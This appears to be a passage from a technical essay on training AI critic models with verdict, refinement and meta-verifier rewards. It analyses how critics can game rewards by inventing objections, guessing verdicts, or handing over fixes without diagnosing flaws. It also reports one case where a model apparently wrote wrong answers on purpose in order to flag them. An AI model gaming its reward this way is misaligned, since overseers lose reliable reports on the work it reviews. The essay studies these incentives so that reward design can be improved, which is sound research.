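| The same, then mostly sound code with real bugs | 65% | 14% |

Training with sound code made the detector much more precise, but it then missed nearly all the bugs. Replacing the planted bugs in the second stage with 626 real ones improved precision and recall. The planted bugs were still necessary, because a detector trained only on the mostly sound set with real bugs never reported anything.

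Including error-free examples in the training data can't make up for unrealistic planted errors. In Wu and colleagues' training data, 80% of the examples contained no mistake, yet the models still missed most natural errors in nearly every test.

The number of clean controls CriticGPT had is unclear. McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of its training data came from tampering, but their published token counts imply about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones. Some of the unaltered programs also had bugs, since ChatGPT makes mistakes. If a developer treats such a program as a clean control, training will penalise the critic for reporting a real bug.

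Even a detector trained on real bugs and mostly sound code raises many false alarms. He and colleagues ran the final version of their detector on more than a thousand open-source projects and inspected 100 of its warnings about wrong variables. Of these, 50 were real bugs, 10 were minor quality problems and 40 were false alarms.

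## Can a critic be rewarded for the improvement it brings about?

A developer who plants errors knows in advance what a critic should find, but a critic can also be trained without a list of flaws. The critic writes a critique, a second model (the *reviser*) reads it and rewrites the work, and a test or a known answer shows whether the new version is right. The critic's *refinement reward* depends on that result. Nobody has to judge the critique itself, and the critic practises on mistakes a model really made, which avoids the mismatch between planted and natural errors.

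### Unit tests as the judge

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to code with a method called CTRL. The critic and the reviser both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The reviser wrote both the original programs and the revisions, and it stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from the critic. The 18,820 training problems came from programming competitions and had *unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one.

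In the first stage, the model wrote critiques with hints from the test results, such as an input on which the program had failed. It then learned to write the same critiques without the hints. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the critic wrote eight critiques of each program and the reviser produced one revision from each. A critique earned 1 if its revision passed every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each critique with the others in its group:

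advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight revisions pass, the critiques that led to them each get an advantage of about +1.7, and the other six critiques each get about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. Xie and colleagues first tried an older algorithm that trains a separate network to predict the reward, but that network's predictions were too unstable.

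On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, one round of critique and revision gave these results:

| Critic | Programs passing at the end | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL, both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

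The last two columns are shares of all the problems, and only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with, so the fully trained critic's advice broke about one correct program in nine. Before reinforcement learning, its advice broke more than one in three. About two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from fixing more incorrect ones.

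Five rounds of critique and revision raised the pass rate to 16.24%. The critic also raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, a stronger coding model, from 20.61% to 23.03% in one round. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic's advice (35.36%) than with CTRL's (33.39%).

Reinforcement learning barely changed how well the critic told right programs from wrong ones. The F1 score of its verdicts rose from 61% to 68.6% in the first stage, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69%.

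### Better advice without better judgment

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found the same weakness and investigated where it came from. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on school mathematics problems with three versions of the refinement reward:

1. The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. It earns the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score.
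3. It earns 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

With the first two, the critic became too conservative. It spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. With the third, it became too aggressive, correcting more wrong answers without reducing the damage to right ones. Under all three, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

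The first two rewards give the critic the same incentives because they differ only by the original answer's score, which is fixed before the critic writes. Suppose that an objection leads the reviser to fix a wrong answer 20% of the time and to spoil a right one 40% of the time, and that approval leaves the answer unchanged. Under the first reward, objecting raises the critic's expected reward only if the answer is at least 67% likely to be wrong. Under the third, spoiling a right answer loses 0.2 points instead of 1, so the threshold falls to 29%. The critic's threshold for objecting therefore depends partly on how the reviser responds, and none of the three rewards gives credit for a correct verdict in itself.

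Critique-RL adds that credit. In stage 1, the critic maximises

r_verdict − β × (distance from the starting model)

where r_verdict is 1 if the critic's verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In stage 2, it maximises

r_refine + β₁ × r_verdict − β₂ × (distance from the stage 1 model)

where r_refine is the first of the three refinement rewards. The distance terms (technically, KL divergences) discourage the critic from drifting far from the model it started as. Stage 1 teaches the critic to judge, and stage 2 teaches it to give useful advice without forgetting how to judge.

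On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 45.7% correctly on its own. After revising its answers with a critic, it reached 53.9% when the critic was trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% when it was trained by Critique-RL's. The critics differed more in the accuracy of their verdicts, which were correct 71.4% of the time for CTRL and 85.2% for Critique-RL. Training the answering model by reinforcement learning, with no critic, gave 49.8% on the problems, and a method that teaches a model to correct itself gave 56.5%.

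Xi and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using 3-billion-parameter models. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Version | MATH: right after revision | MATH: correct verdicts | AQuA: right after revision | AQuA: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| No stage 1 | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| No stage 2 | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
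| Stage 2 without its verdict and distance terms | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Stage 2 with the second refinement reward | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Stage 2 with the third refinement reward | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

The full method did best in every column, but some of the margins are too small to mean much. The first and second refinement rewards should have the same effect on training, so the 2.8-point gap between them on AQuA is probably chance. Dropping the verdict and distance terms in stage 2 caused the clearest loss, lowering verdict accuracy by 5 points on MATH and 8 on AQuA.

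Accurate verdicts help less when the reviser is already strong. With a 72-billion-parameter reviser, the 7-billion-parameter critic correctly judged 89.2% of answers to a set of MATH problems, but revision raised the share of right answers only from 79.1% to 80.3%.

### Crediting revisions only after a correct rejection

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, started from the opposite problem, a critic that gave good verdicts but advice that barely helped. They trained a 14-billion-parameter critic on about 10,000 example critiques and tested it on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest. Its verdicts were 80.6% correct, up from 51.8% before training. But when the answering model used the critiques to revise its work, its score rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. They found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through superficial or faulty reasoning, and that its suggestions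 were vague. The 80.6% may also overstate the critic's ability. If the test answers were wrong as often as the answering model's usually are, a critic that rejected all of them would have scored about 86%.

RefCritic's reward is

R = R_verdict + λ × R_refine

R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict. R_refine is the share of eight revisions that are right, but it counts only if the original answer was wrong and the critic rejected it. A critic therefore earns nothing extra when a right answer survives its criticism. To save computing time, Tang and colleagues first trained with λ = 0, which needs no revisions, and then switched to λ = 1. To see what the refinement reward contributed, they also continued training one critic with λ = 0. The answering model then got these scores after revision:

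| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example critiques only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then the verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more of the verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Training with the refinement reward led to scores 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than further training on verdicts alone. It helped less for a critic built from a stronger reasoning model, where the λ = 1 stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered the other two scores.

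The critics also got better at locating mistakes, although their training data didn't label the faulty steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the weaker model's score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 out of 100, so that model must have learned more than how to guess verdicts and hint at answers.

### Naming a failure that a program can check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does without a reviser. The critic names one likely failure in the work, and an external *validator* checks it. For a short biography, the critic picks a claim that is probably wrong and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. For a program, the critic proposes a test case and the validator runs it. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the failure is real and 0 if it isn't, and the author model gets the reverse. Training both models together pushes the author to make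 fewer errors and the critic to find those that remain.

RLAC's main benefit is that it needs fewer checks. It raised the share of accurate facts in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. In programming, RLAC gained only 1.5 points on average over the untrained instruction-following model, but it ran 192,000 test cases, compared with 7.86 million for a competing method.

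The validator has to be reliable. When the researchers replaced its rulings with random ones, the biographies ended up slightly less accurate than before training. The critic also has to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the author model learned to avoid the faults it looked for, partly by including fewer facts. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% in three rounds, while a critic that continued training stayed above 39%. *ExecuCritic* (2026) likewise trains its critic on the coding model's changing output, so the critic learns the coder's current mistakes.

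RLAC's critic gets no reward for recognising sound work, because it always has to name a failure. After 16 rounds of training on biographies, about 60% of the facts it flagged as wrong were correct. These false objections do little harm when a validator filters them out, but a person reading the critic's output would have to filter them out themselves.

### What each reward pays in four cases

The two versions of `n_lists` show how these rewards differ. The faulty program makes n references to one shared list, and the sound one makes n separate lists. Suppose the tests check that appending to one list leaves the others alone and that n = 0 gives an empty list. The critic raises one objection and declares the program incorrect. The reviser responds as follows:

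| Program | Objection | What the reviser does | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | True: the entries share one list | Makes separate lists | Pass |
| Faulty | False: it crashes when n is 0 | Adds a special case for 0 and keeps the shared list | Fail |
| Sound | True: the name isn't descriptive | Keeps the name and adds a comment | Pass |
| Sound | False: it crashes when n is 0 | Ignores the objection | Pass |

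Leaving out the distance terms, and setting β₁ = 0.2 and λ = 1, the critic earns:

| Case | CTRL | Critique-RL, stage 2 | RefCritic | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program, true objection | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Faulty program, false objection | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound program, true objection (a nitpick) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound program, false objection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the critic had approved the sound program instead, it would have received a reward of 1 from CTRL, 1.2 from Critique-RL and 1 from RefCritic. Inventing the crash doesn't lower the critic's reward under CTRL, because the program still passes its tests. It lowers the reward by 0.2 under Critique-RL and by 1 under RefCritic. The Critique-RL penalty depends entirely on β₁, which Xi and colleagues give as 0.2 in their main text and 0.9 in an appendix, where they report that the results aren't sensitive to it. RefCritic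 also gives a reward of 1 for the false objection to the faulty program, since the verdict happened to be correct. RLAC is the only one of the four that consistently rewards the true objection more than the false one on the basis of their content, but it can't reward approval at all.

The second row depends on luck. A reviser told about a crash that doesn't exist might rewrite the whole function and remove the shared list by accident. The false objection would then earn as much as the true one under every reward except RLAC's.

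### Objections that the reviser ignores

Under CTRL, a false objection to sound work lowers the critic's reward only when the reviser acts on it. If the objection leads the reviser to spoil the program 40% of the time, the critic loses 0.4 points on average. If that happens 5% of the time, the critic loses 0.05. So the better the reviser becomes at ignoring false objections, the less the critic learns to avoid making them.

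Revisers can learn to respond better to challenges. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models that answer science questions and then face a challenge from a user. The model earns 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It loses 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. For a 9-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the final answer produced a net gain from the challenge of just 0.17 points, while rewarding these transitions, before any adjustment of their weights, produced a gain of 4.2 points. The challenges came from templates and contained no real criticism, so the experiment shows only how a model reacts to pressure. But pairing such a reviser with a critic trained like CTRL would remove part of the critic's incentive to be accurate.

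Adding a refinement reward can weaken a verdict reward in the same way. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer questions and to criticise answers. A correct verdict earns 0.7. Because a critic can guess the verdict without understanding the fault, the paper also tests a second reward, given when the revised answer is right. This adds 0.1 if the critic approved the original answer and 0.7 if it rejected it. Approving a right answer then earns 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, while wrongly rejecting it earns 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 if the reviser ignores the criticism. The penalty for a false objection therefore shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1. The second reward still improved the model's verdicts in the paper's tests, perhaps because the reviser often acted on false objections and spoiled right answers, so the critic missed the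 reward.

That paper also describes a risk of letting a critic influence the work it reviews. When the researchers trained the model only on its critiques while it still wrote the answers, it appeared to write wrong answers on purpose and then mark them all wrong, which earned a high reward for its verdicts. CTRL and Critique-RL avoid this problem by keeping the answering model fixed.

*ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, separates the two rewards more cleanly. Feedback that brings no visible improvement counts as neutral. A separate term subtracts up to one point when the critic gives a low score to a right answer, so a false rejection lowers the critic's reward even if the reviser ignores it.

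### Supplying the answer without finding the flaw

A critic can also earn a refinement reward by supplying the solution instead of explaining the flaw. If its critique of the faulty `n_lists` is only "use `[[] for _ in range(n)]`", the revision passes and the critic gets the full reward without mentioning the shared list. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, and RefCritic filtered its initial examples to remove critiques that risked giving away the solution. Neither reward formula penalizes such critiques.

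A sample critique from CTRL, the critic trained by Xie and colleagues, gives advice that would fix a program even though part of its diagnosis is wrong. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that have at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two numbers, so it counts any substring that meets both conditions twice. For the string 01 with k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The critique touches on this overlap, but it also wrongly claims that the program doesn't consider every substring. It then recommends checking every substring in turn and counting those that qualify. A reviser that follows this advice will get the right count whether or not the diagnosis was correct, but the new program will be slower than the original. On LiveCodeBench, the source of this example, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL's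 advice ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

The refinement reward doesn't distinguish a true diagnosis from a false one beside it. That may not matter to someone who only wants working code, but someone who has to decide whether to trust the code, or an author who wants to understand the mistake, needs the true diagnosis.

Sometimes the reviser would have improved the work without any help. To measure this, researchers can have the reviser try again with no critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) ran this comparison with AI agents that shop on a simulated website and carry out simulated science experiments, and found that the critic's advice consistently helped more than a fresh attempt. A developer could build the same comparison into the reward by subtracting the average score of revisions made without a critique. This would show whether the critic helps more than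 a fresh attempt does, but, as with Critique-RL's second reward, it wouldn't change which critique of a given answer scores best.

### Writing without a test

CTRL needs unit tests, and Critique-RL and RefCritic need questions with known answers, but essays and research papers have neither. The obvious substitute is to have a model score the work before and after revision. Xi and colleagues tried this with summaries of news articles, using a public reward model to score each summary and rewarding the critic both for predicting that score and for raising it. The critic's average prediction error fell from 2.77 to 0.98, and the revised summaries scored higher than those written with an untrained critic's help. But the same reward model supplied the training reward and the final scores, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries became better or only got higher scores from that model.

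*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for critiques of creative writing and long research reports. A judge model reads the instructions, first draft, critique and revision together. It scores the critique from 1 to 10 based on whether it identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed the critique and whether that particular aspect improved. This is meant to deny credit to a vague critique that happens to precede a good revision.

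They compared critics on a writing benchmark where the first drafts averaged 72.33 points:

| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
| 8-billion critic, rewarded for how good its critiques looked | +1.90 |
| 8-billion critic, rewarded for how much the draft improved | +2.11 |
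| 8-billion critic, rewarded by the combined judgment | +2.78 |

The reviser achieved about a third of the best result without any critique. The combined reward beat the plain refinement reward by less than a point on the benchmark, which was scored by a model. Human readers gave the combined reward some independent support. Three students compared texts from writers trained with the help of different critics. By majority vote, they preferred the combined-reward version on 35 of 50 prompts and the version based on the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic on 7.

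The experiment also shows how much a refinement reward depends on the reviser. The judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the same reviser improved only slightly more with them on average. Larger revisers improved much more with the same critiques. A true objection gets little reward if the reviser can't act on it, and this already happens in code. On CodeContests, Qwen2.5-Coder repaired only about 5% of its wrong programs with CTRL's help, so most true objections would have received no reward.

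For research papers, this would be a serious bias. If a clinical trial assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, rewriting the manuscript can't repair it, and an honest revision might only add an admission that the results are unreliable. A missing definition takes one sentence to fix, so a critic rewarded for improving the manuscript would learn to prefer reporting that. For the critic to be rewarded for reporting the biased trial, its reward must depend on whether the objection is true and how much it matters, regardless of whether the authors can fix the flaw.

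## Can a second model check that each objection is real?

If a critic's reward depends on whether its objections are true, something has to judge them during training, and there are far too many for experts to read. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a second model to judge them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this model a *meta-verifier* because they call a critic of mathematical proofs a "verifier".

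### Full reward for an invented objection

Shao and colleagues first trained their critic without a meta-verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The critic reads a proof, lists its objections and gives a score on the same scale. Its reward was R_format × R_score, where R_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and

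R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the critic's score and s is the mathematicians' score.

Suppose a critic grades this flawed proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n: "If n is even, then n² is even, and the sum of two even numbers is even." The proof ignores odd numbers, so it deserves 0. A critic that points this out and gives a score of 0 earns 1 − |0 − 0| = 1. A critic that gives a score of 0 because "the sum of two even numbers can be odd" also earns 1, even though its objection is false, since the formula uses only the scores.

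The formula already discourages critics from inventing errors in a sound proof. Suppose another proof rewrites n² + n as n(n + 1) and uses the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A critic that invents a fatal error and scores the proof 0 gets a reward of 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, and one that invents a minor error and scores it 0.5 gets 0.5. The loophole therefore mainly concerns flawed proofs, where a critic may guess that something is wrong without knowing what.

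A critic's training examples can introduce the same loophole. In *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote critiques with access to the correct solution. The researchers kept every critique whose final verdict was right, without checking its reasons.

### What the meta-verifier adds

To train the meta-verifier, mathematicians scored a set of the critic's own critiques, and reinforcement learning rewarded the meta-verifier for matching their scores. It receives the problem, the proof and the critique, and applies these rules:

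- If every objection is unfounded, the critique gets 0.
- If some objections are unfounded and others hold up, it gets 0.5.
- If every objection holds up, or there are none, it gets 1. This drops to 0.5 if the critique is badly worded or its score doesn't follow from its objections.

Shao and colleagues then continued training the critic with the reward

R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. If the layout is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, the critic now earns:

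| Proof | Objections | Critic's score | R_score | R_meta | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Real: odd numbers are missing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | Invented: two even numbers can have an odd sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | Invented: the factorisation is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

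Inventing an objection to the flawed proof now gets no reward, whereas before it got as much as finding the real flaw. In the fourth row, the critic reports no flaws and gives the proof a 1. R_meta is 1 even if the proof is obviously wrong, because the meta-verifier judges only the objections a critique contains. Only R_score can lower the reward for missing a flaw, and it reduces the reward to 0 only if the proof deserves 0. If the proof has a minor error and deserves 0.5, the critic still gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

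Under these rules, oddly, a critic does best by listing more objections when it doesn't know what is wrong. Once it has found one fatal error that it is sure of, it already earns the full reward, and any further objection can only lower the reward. But if it is sure that a proof is fatally flawed and can't find the flaw, a single guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. Ten independent guesses of that quality earn about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that at least one is right, and a partly right list gets half marks.

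### Did the objections become truer?

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and training had rewarded the critic for raising the same number. It could have gone up because the objections became truer, or because they became more likely to pass the meta-verifier's check whether or not they were true.

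The averages also include critiques with no objections, which normally score 1. If half the critiques had no objections, the average quality of the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

The mathematicians' assessment of the finished system is more independent. The final model wrote proofs, criticised them and revised them, and the mathematicians graded the proofs it rated highest. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. A critic that invented most of its objections would probably not have been much help in revising proofs. However, these results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because Shao and colleagues report no results for a version of the system trained without it.

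### Comparing objections with expert-marked errors

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, which includes 888 AI-written proofs in university mathematics. Experts marked the first fatal error in each flawed proof, along with any minor errors before it, and explained what was wrong. An objection counts as matching only if it identifies the right step for essentially the right reason. An objection to an unmarked step before the fatal error counts as false. After the fatal error, where the experts could stop marking, an objection counts as false only if the proof's text doesn't support it.

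A critique of a flawed proof scores 1 if it finds all the relevant errors and makes no significant false objections. It scores 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses a minor one or adds a few false objections, 0.5 if it rejects the proof for mostly wrong reasons, and 0 if it accepts the proof. The last column below divides the score on flawed proofs by the share of those proofs that the model rejected.

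| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs | Average credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 |

GPT-5.5 rejected almost twice as many flawed proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but its reasons matched the experts' less well. Claude may have rejected only the proofs whose faults were easiest to see. The scores combine false objections with missed errors, so they don't give a rate for either.

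A meta-verifier does this scoring too, and it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. But its task is much easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, because it is given the experts' marks and only has to compare against them. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge an objection without an answer key.

Kong and colleagues also used these scores as a reward and found some evidence that checking reasons improves a critic. They trained one version of a 35-billion-parameter critic on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. On 94 proofs held back from training, both accepted about 66% of the sound ones, but the version trained on reasons as well rejected 72.1% of the flawed ones, compared with 67.3% for the other. The test set is small, so the difference is only a few proofs. Unlike DeepSeek's result, this one is based on expert labels.

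Their reward only partly removes the incentive to invent objections, since rejecting a flawed proof for an invented reason still earns 0.5. If a critic has found no error but estimates that the proof is more than 67% likely to be flawed, inventing an error has a higher expected reward than approving the proof. Under DeepSeek's product reward, an invented reason earns nothing.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

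As the model that writes proofs improves, its mistakes get harder to find, and the critic needs new examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring of these proofs as follows:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier judges each critique that raises objections several times, and a majority vote decides whether the critique is valid.
3. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
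4. If no critique contains a valid objection, the proof gets 1.
5. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human scoring. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

Repetition helps both the critic and the meta-verifier. If the critic identifies a subtle error in only 10% of its critiques, twenty critiques have an 88% chance of including it at least once. If the meta-verifier judges an objection correctly 80% of the time, a majority of five independent judgments is right 94% of the time.

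These calculations assume that the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If the critic never notices a certain kind of error, the procedure will label every proof containing it as sound, however many critiques it collects. Voting can also make a consistent mistake more likely. A false objection that the meta-verifier accepts 60% of the time will win a majority of five votes 68% of the time.

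In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that having a model review its own work added little once its repeated checks had been put to a vote. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check solutions to mathematical problems, then trained a smaller critic on its labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step, the critic scored 63.9 out of 100 when the labels came from a single check and 67.5 when they came from a majority vote of 16 checks on each step. Voting only on the overall verdict gave a score of 66.6. Having the model then criticise and revise the winning check raised this to 66.9, but in a version of the critic that explained its judgments, the same extra step lowered the score from 65.0 to 63.7.

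### Is checking an objection easier than finding one?

Meta-verification relies on the assumption that judging an objection is easier than finding one. A checker who is given an objection knows where to look and what to look for, and so doesn't have to search the whole proof. Shao and colleagues assert that judging is easier but don't measure whether it is.

The most direct test is in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It describes OSVerify, the AI verifier that found mistakes in eleven of OpenAI's mathematics preprints. OSVerify splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each. A checker then reads the full proof with one possible error at a time and labels the error not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the proof if the checker is confident enough that at least one error is substantial.

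Nie and colleagues used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge whole proofs and proposed errors, both on research-level problems. They measured how often it scored a randomly chosen bad item higher than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors. However, the two results come from different items, and some of the proposed errors may have been obviously wrong.

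The results of the whole system are more convincing. Nie and colleagues compared it with 16 votes by the same model on the whole proof, setting both methods to reject no more than 5% of sound proofs. They then rejected these shares of the flawed proofs:

| Test | Votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
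| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On the research problems, OSVerify also did better when both methods had the same computing budget, so its advantage there didn't come just from using more computation. The thresholds for both methods were set on the test data, which probably makes all these figures somewhat optimistic.

OSVerify needs a very accurate checker, because it rejects a sound proof if the checker accepts even one false objection. If the search produces 20 false objections to a sound proof and the checker has an independent 1% chance of accepting each one, OSVerify will wrongly reject the proof about 18% of the time.

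Evidence from people is weaker. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates work on multiple-choice questions in three stages. Some answered the questions directly, others compared two of those answers and explained which was right, and others compared two of those explanations. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% in the first stage to 82.5% in the second and 90.6% in the third, and the time taken changed little.

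But people at each stage could also see all the earlier work. To allow for this, Wen and colleagues compared the third group with majority votes by the second group that took about the same total effort. The third group's advantage shrank to 4 points in mathematics and 0 to 2.6 points in the other four subjects. Each subject had only 64 questions, so even the largest gap amounts to fewer than three questions. The experiment also measured whether people chose the right answer, which is different from judging whether an objection is true.

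### Objections that are hard to check

When a critic objects that something is missing, the checker doesn't know where to look. A checker needs only one sentence of the proof to reject the claim that two even numbers can have an odd sum, but it has to read the whole proof to confirm that it never deals with odd numbers. That is easy when the proof is one sentence long. In a long paper with supplementary files, it is almost as much work as reviewing the paper. If the checker also overlooked the passage that Claude Opus 4.5 missed in the air-quality study, it would confirm Claude's false objection.

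An objection can correctly point out that something is missing from a proof even though the proof doesn't need it. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A checker with the same standards would have approved these objections.

DeepSeek's scoring rules avoid some of these disputes by denying full marks to any proof that relies on a result from the literature without also proving it. This makes objections about missing arguments easier to judge in a contest, but nearly every research paper in mathematics would miss full marks under the same rule.

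A checker may also have the same gaps in its knowledge of a field as the critic. Such a checker would have confirmed GPT-5.2's objection to the particle physics paper, because the paper did omit the details.

Wen and colleagues' tests of AI models hint that knowledge matters. Two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, went through the same stages as the human participants, on questions they often got wrong. When they compared critiques instead of answers, both did slightly better on competition mathematics but worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Gemma's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 40.0% to 34.7%. The other declines were smaller, and newer models may do better.

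### Deleting false objections before they do harm

A second check can also be useful without any training. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that uses one. A model writes a solution and tries to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then writes a bug report that sorts its objections into critical errors and gaps in the justification. In an optional next step, the model reviews the report and deletes any objection it decides isn't a real problem. It then revises the solution using the remaining objections, and the cycle repeats.

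With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems. Without it, the same models had scored between 21% and 38% in an independent evaluation, even when each could choose the best of its own 32 attempts. Huang and Yang didn't test the system without the review step, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from it. They also give no figures for the accuracy of the bug reports. In their experience, the model seldom misses critical errors, but some of the gaps it reports wouldn't bother a mathematician. They add that minor gaps may not be well defined, because one reader may see a gap where another sees a concise argument.

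A false objection does less damage here than in training. If it survives the review, the model can still reject it and reword the solution to prevent the misunderstanding. In DeepSeek's training, an objection that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts earns a reward, so the critic becomes more likely to raise similar objections about other proofs.

Huang and Yang accept a solution only if it passes the check five times in a row. If the model misses a particular error half the time, and its attempts are independent, the error has a 3% chance of passing all five checks. But if the model also raises a false alarm about 20% of the time, a sound solution will pass all five only a third of the time. Rejecting that many sound solutions is acceptable when the system can try again, but it would be a poor way to judge an author's only submission.

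### Who checks the checker?

A meta-verifier is also a trained model and makes mistakes. A third model could check the second, and a fourth could check the third, but the chain has to end in something other than a model's opinion.

DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on critiques that mathematicians had scored, but those critiques came from an early version of the critic. As training continues, the critic learns to make whatever objections the meta-verifier accepts, including false ones that weren't in the original sample. People therefore need to keep checking new critiques.

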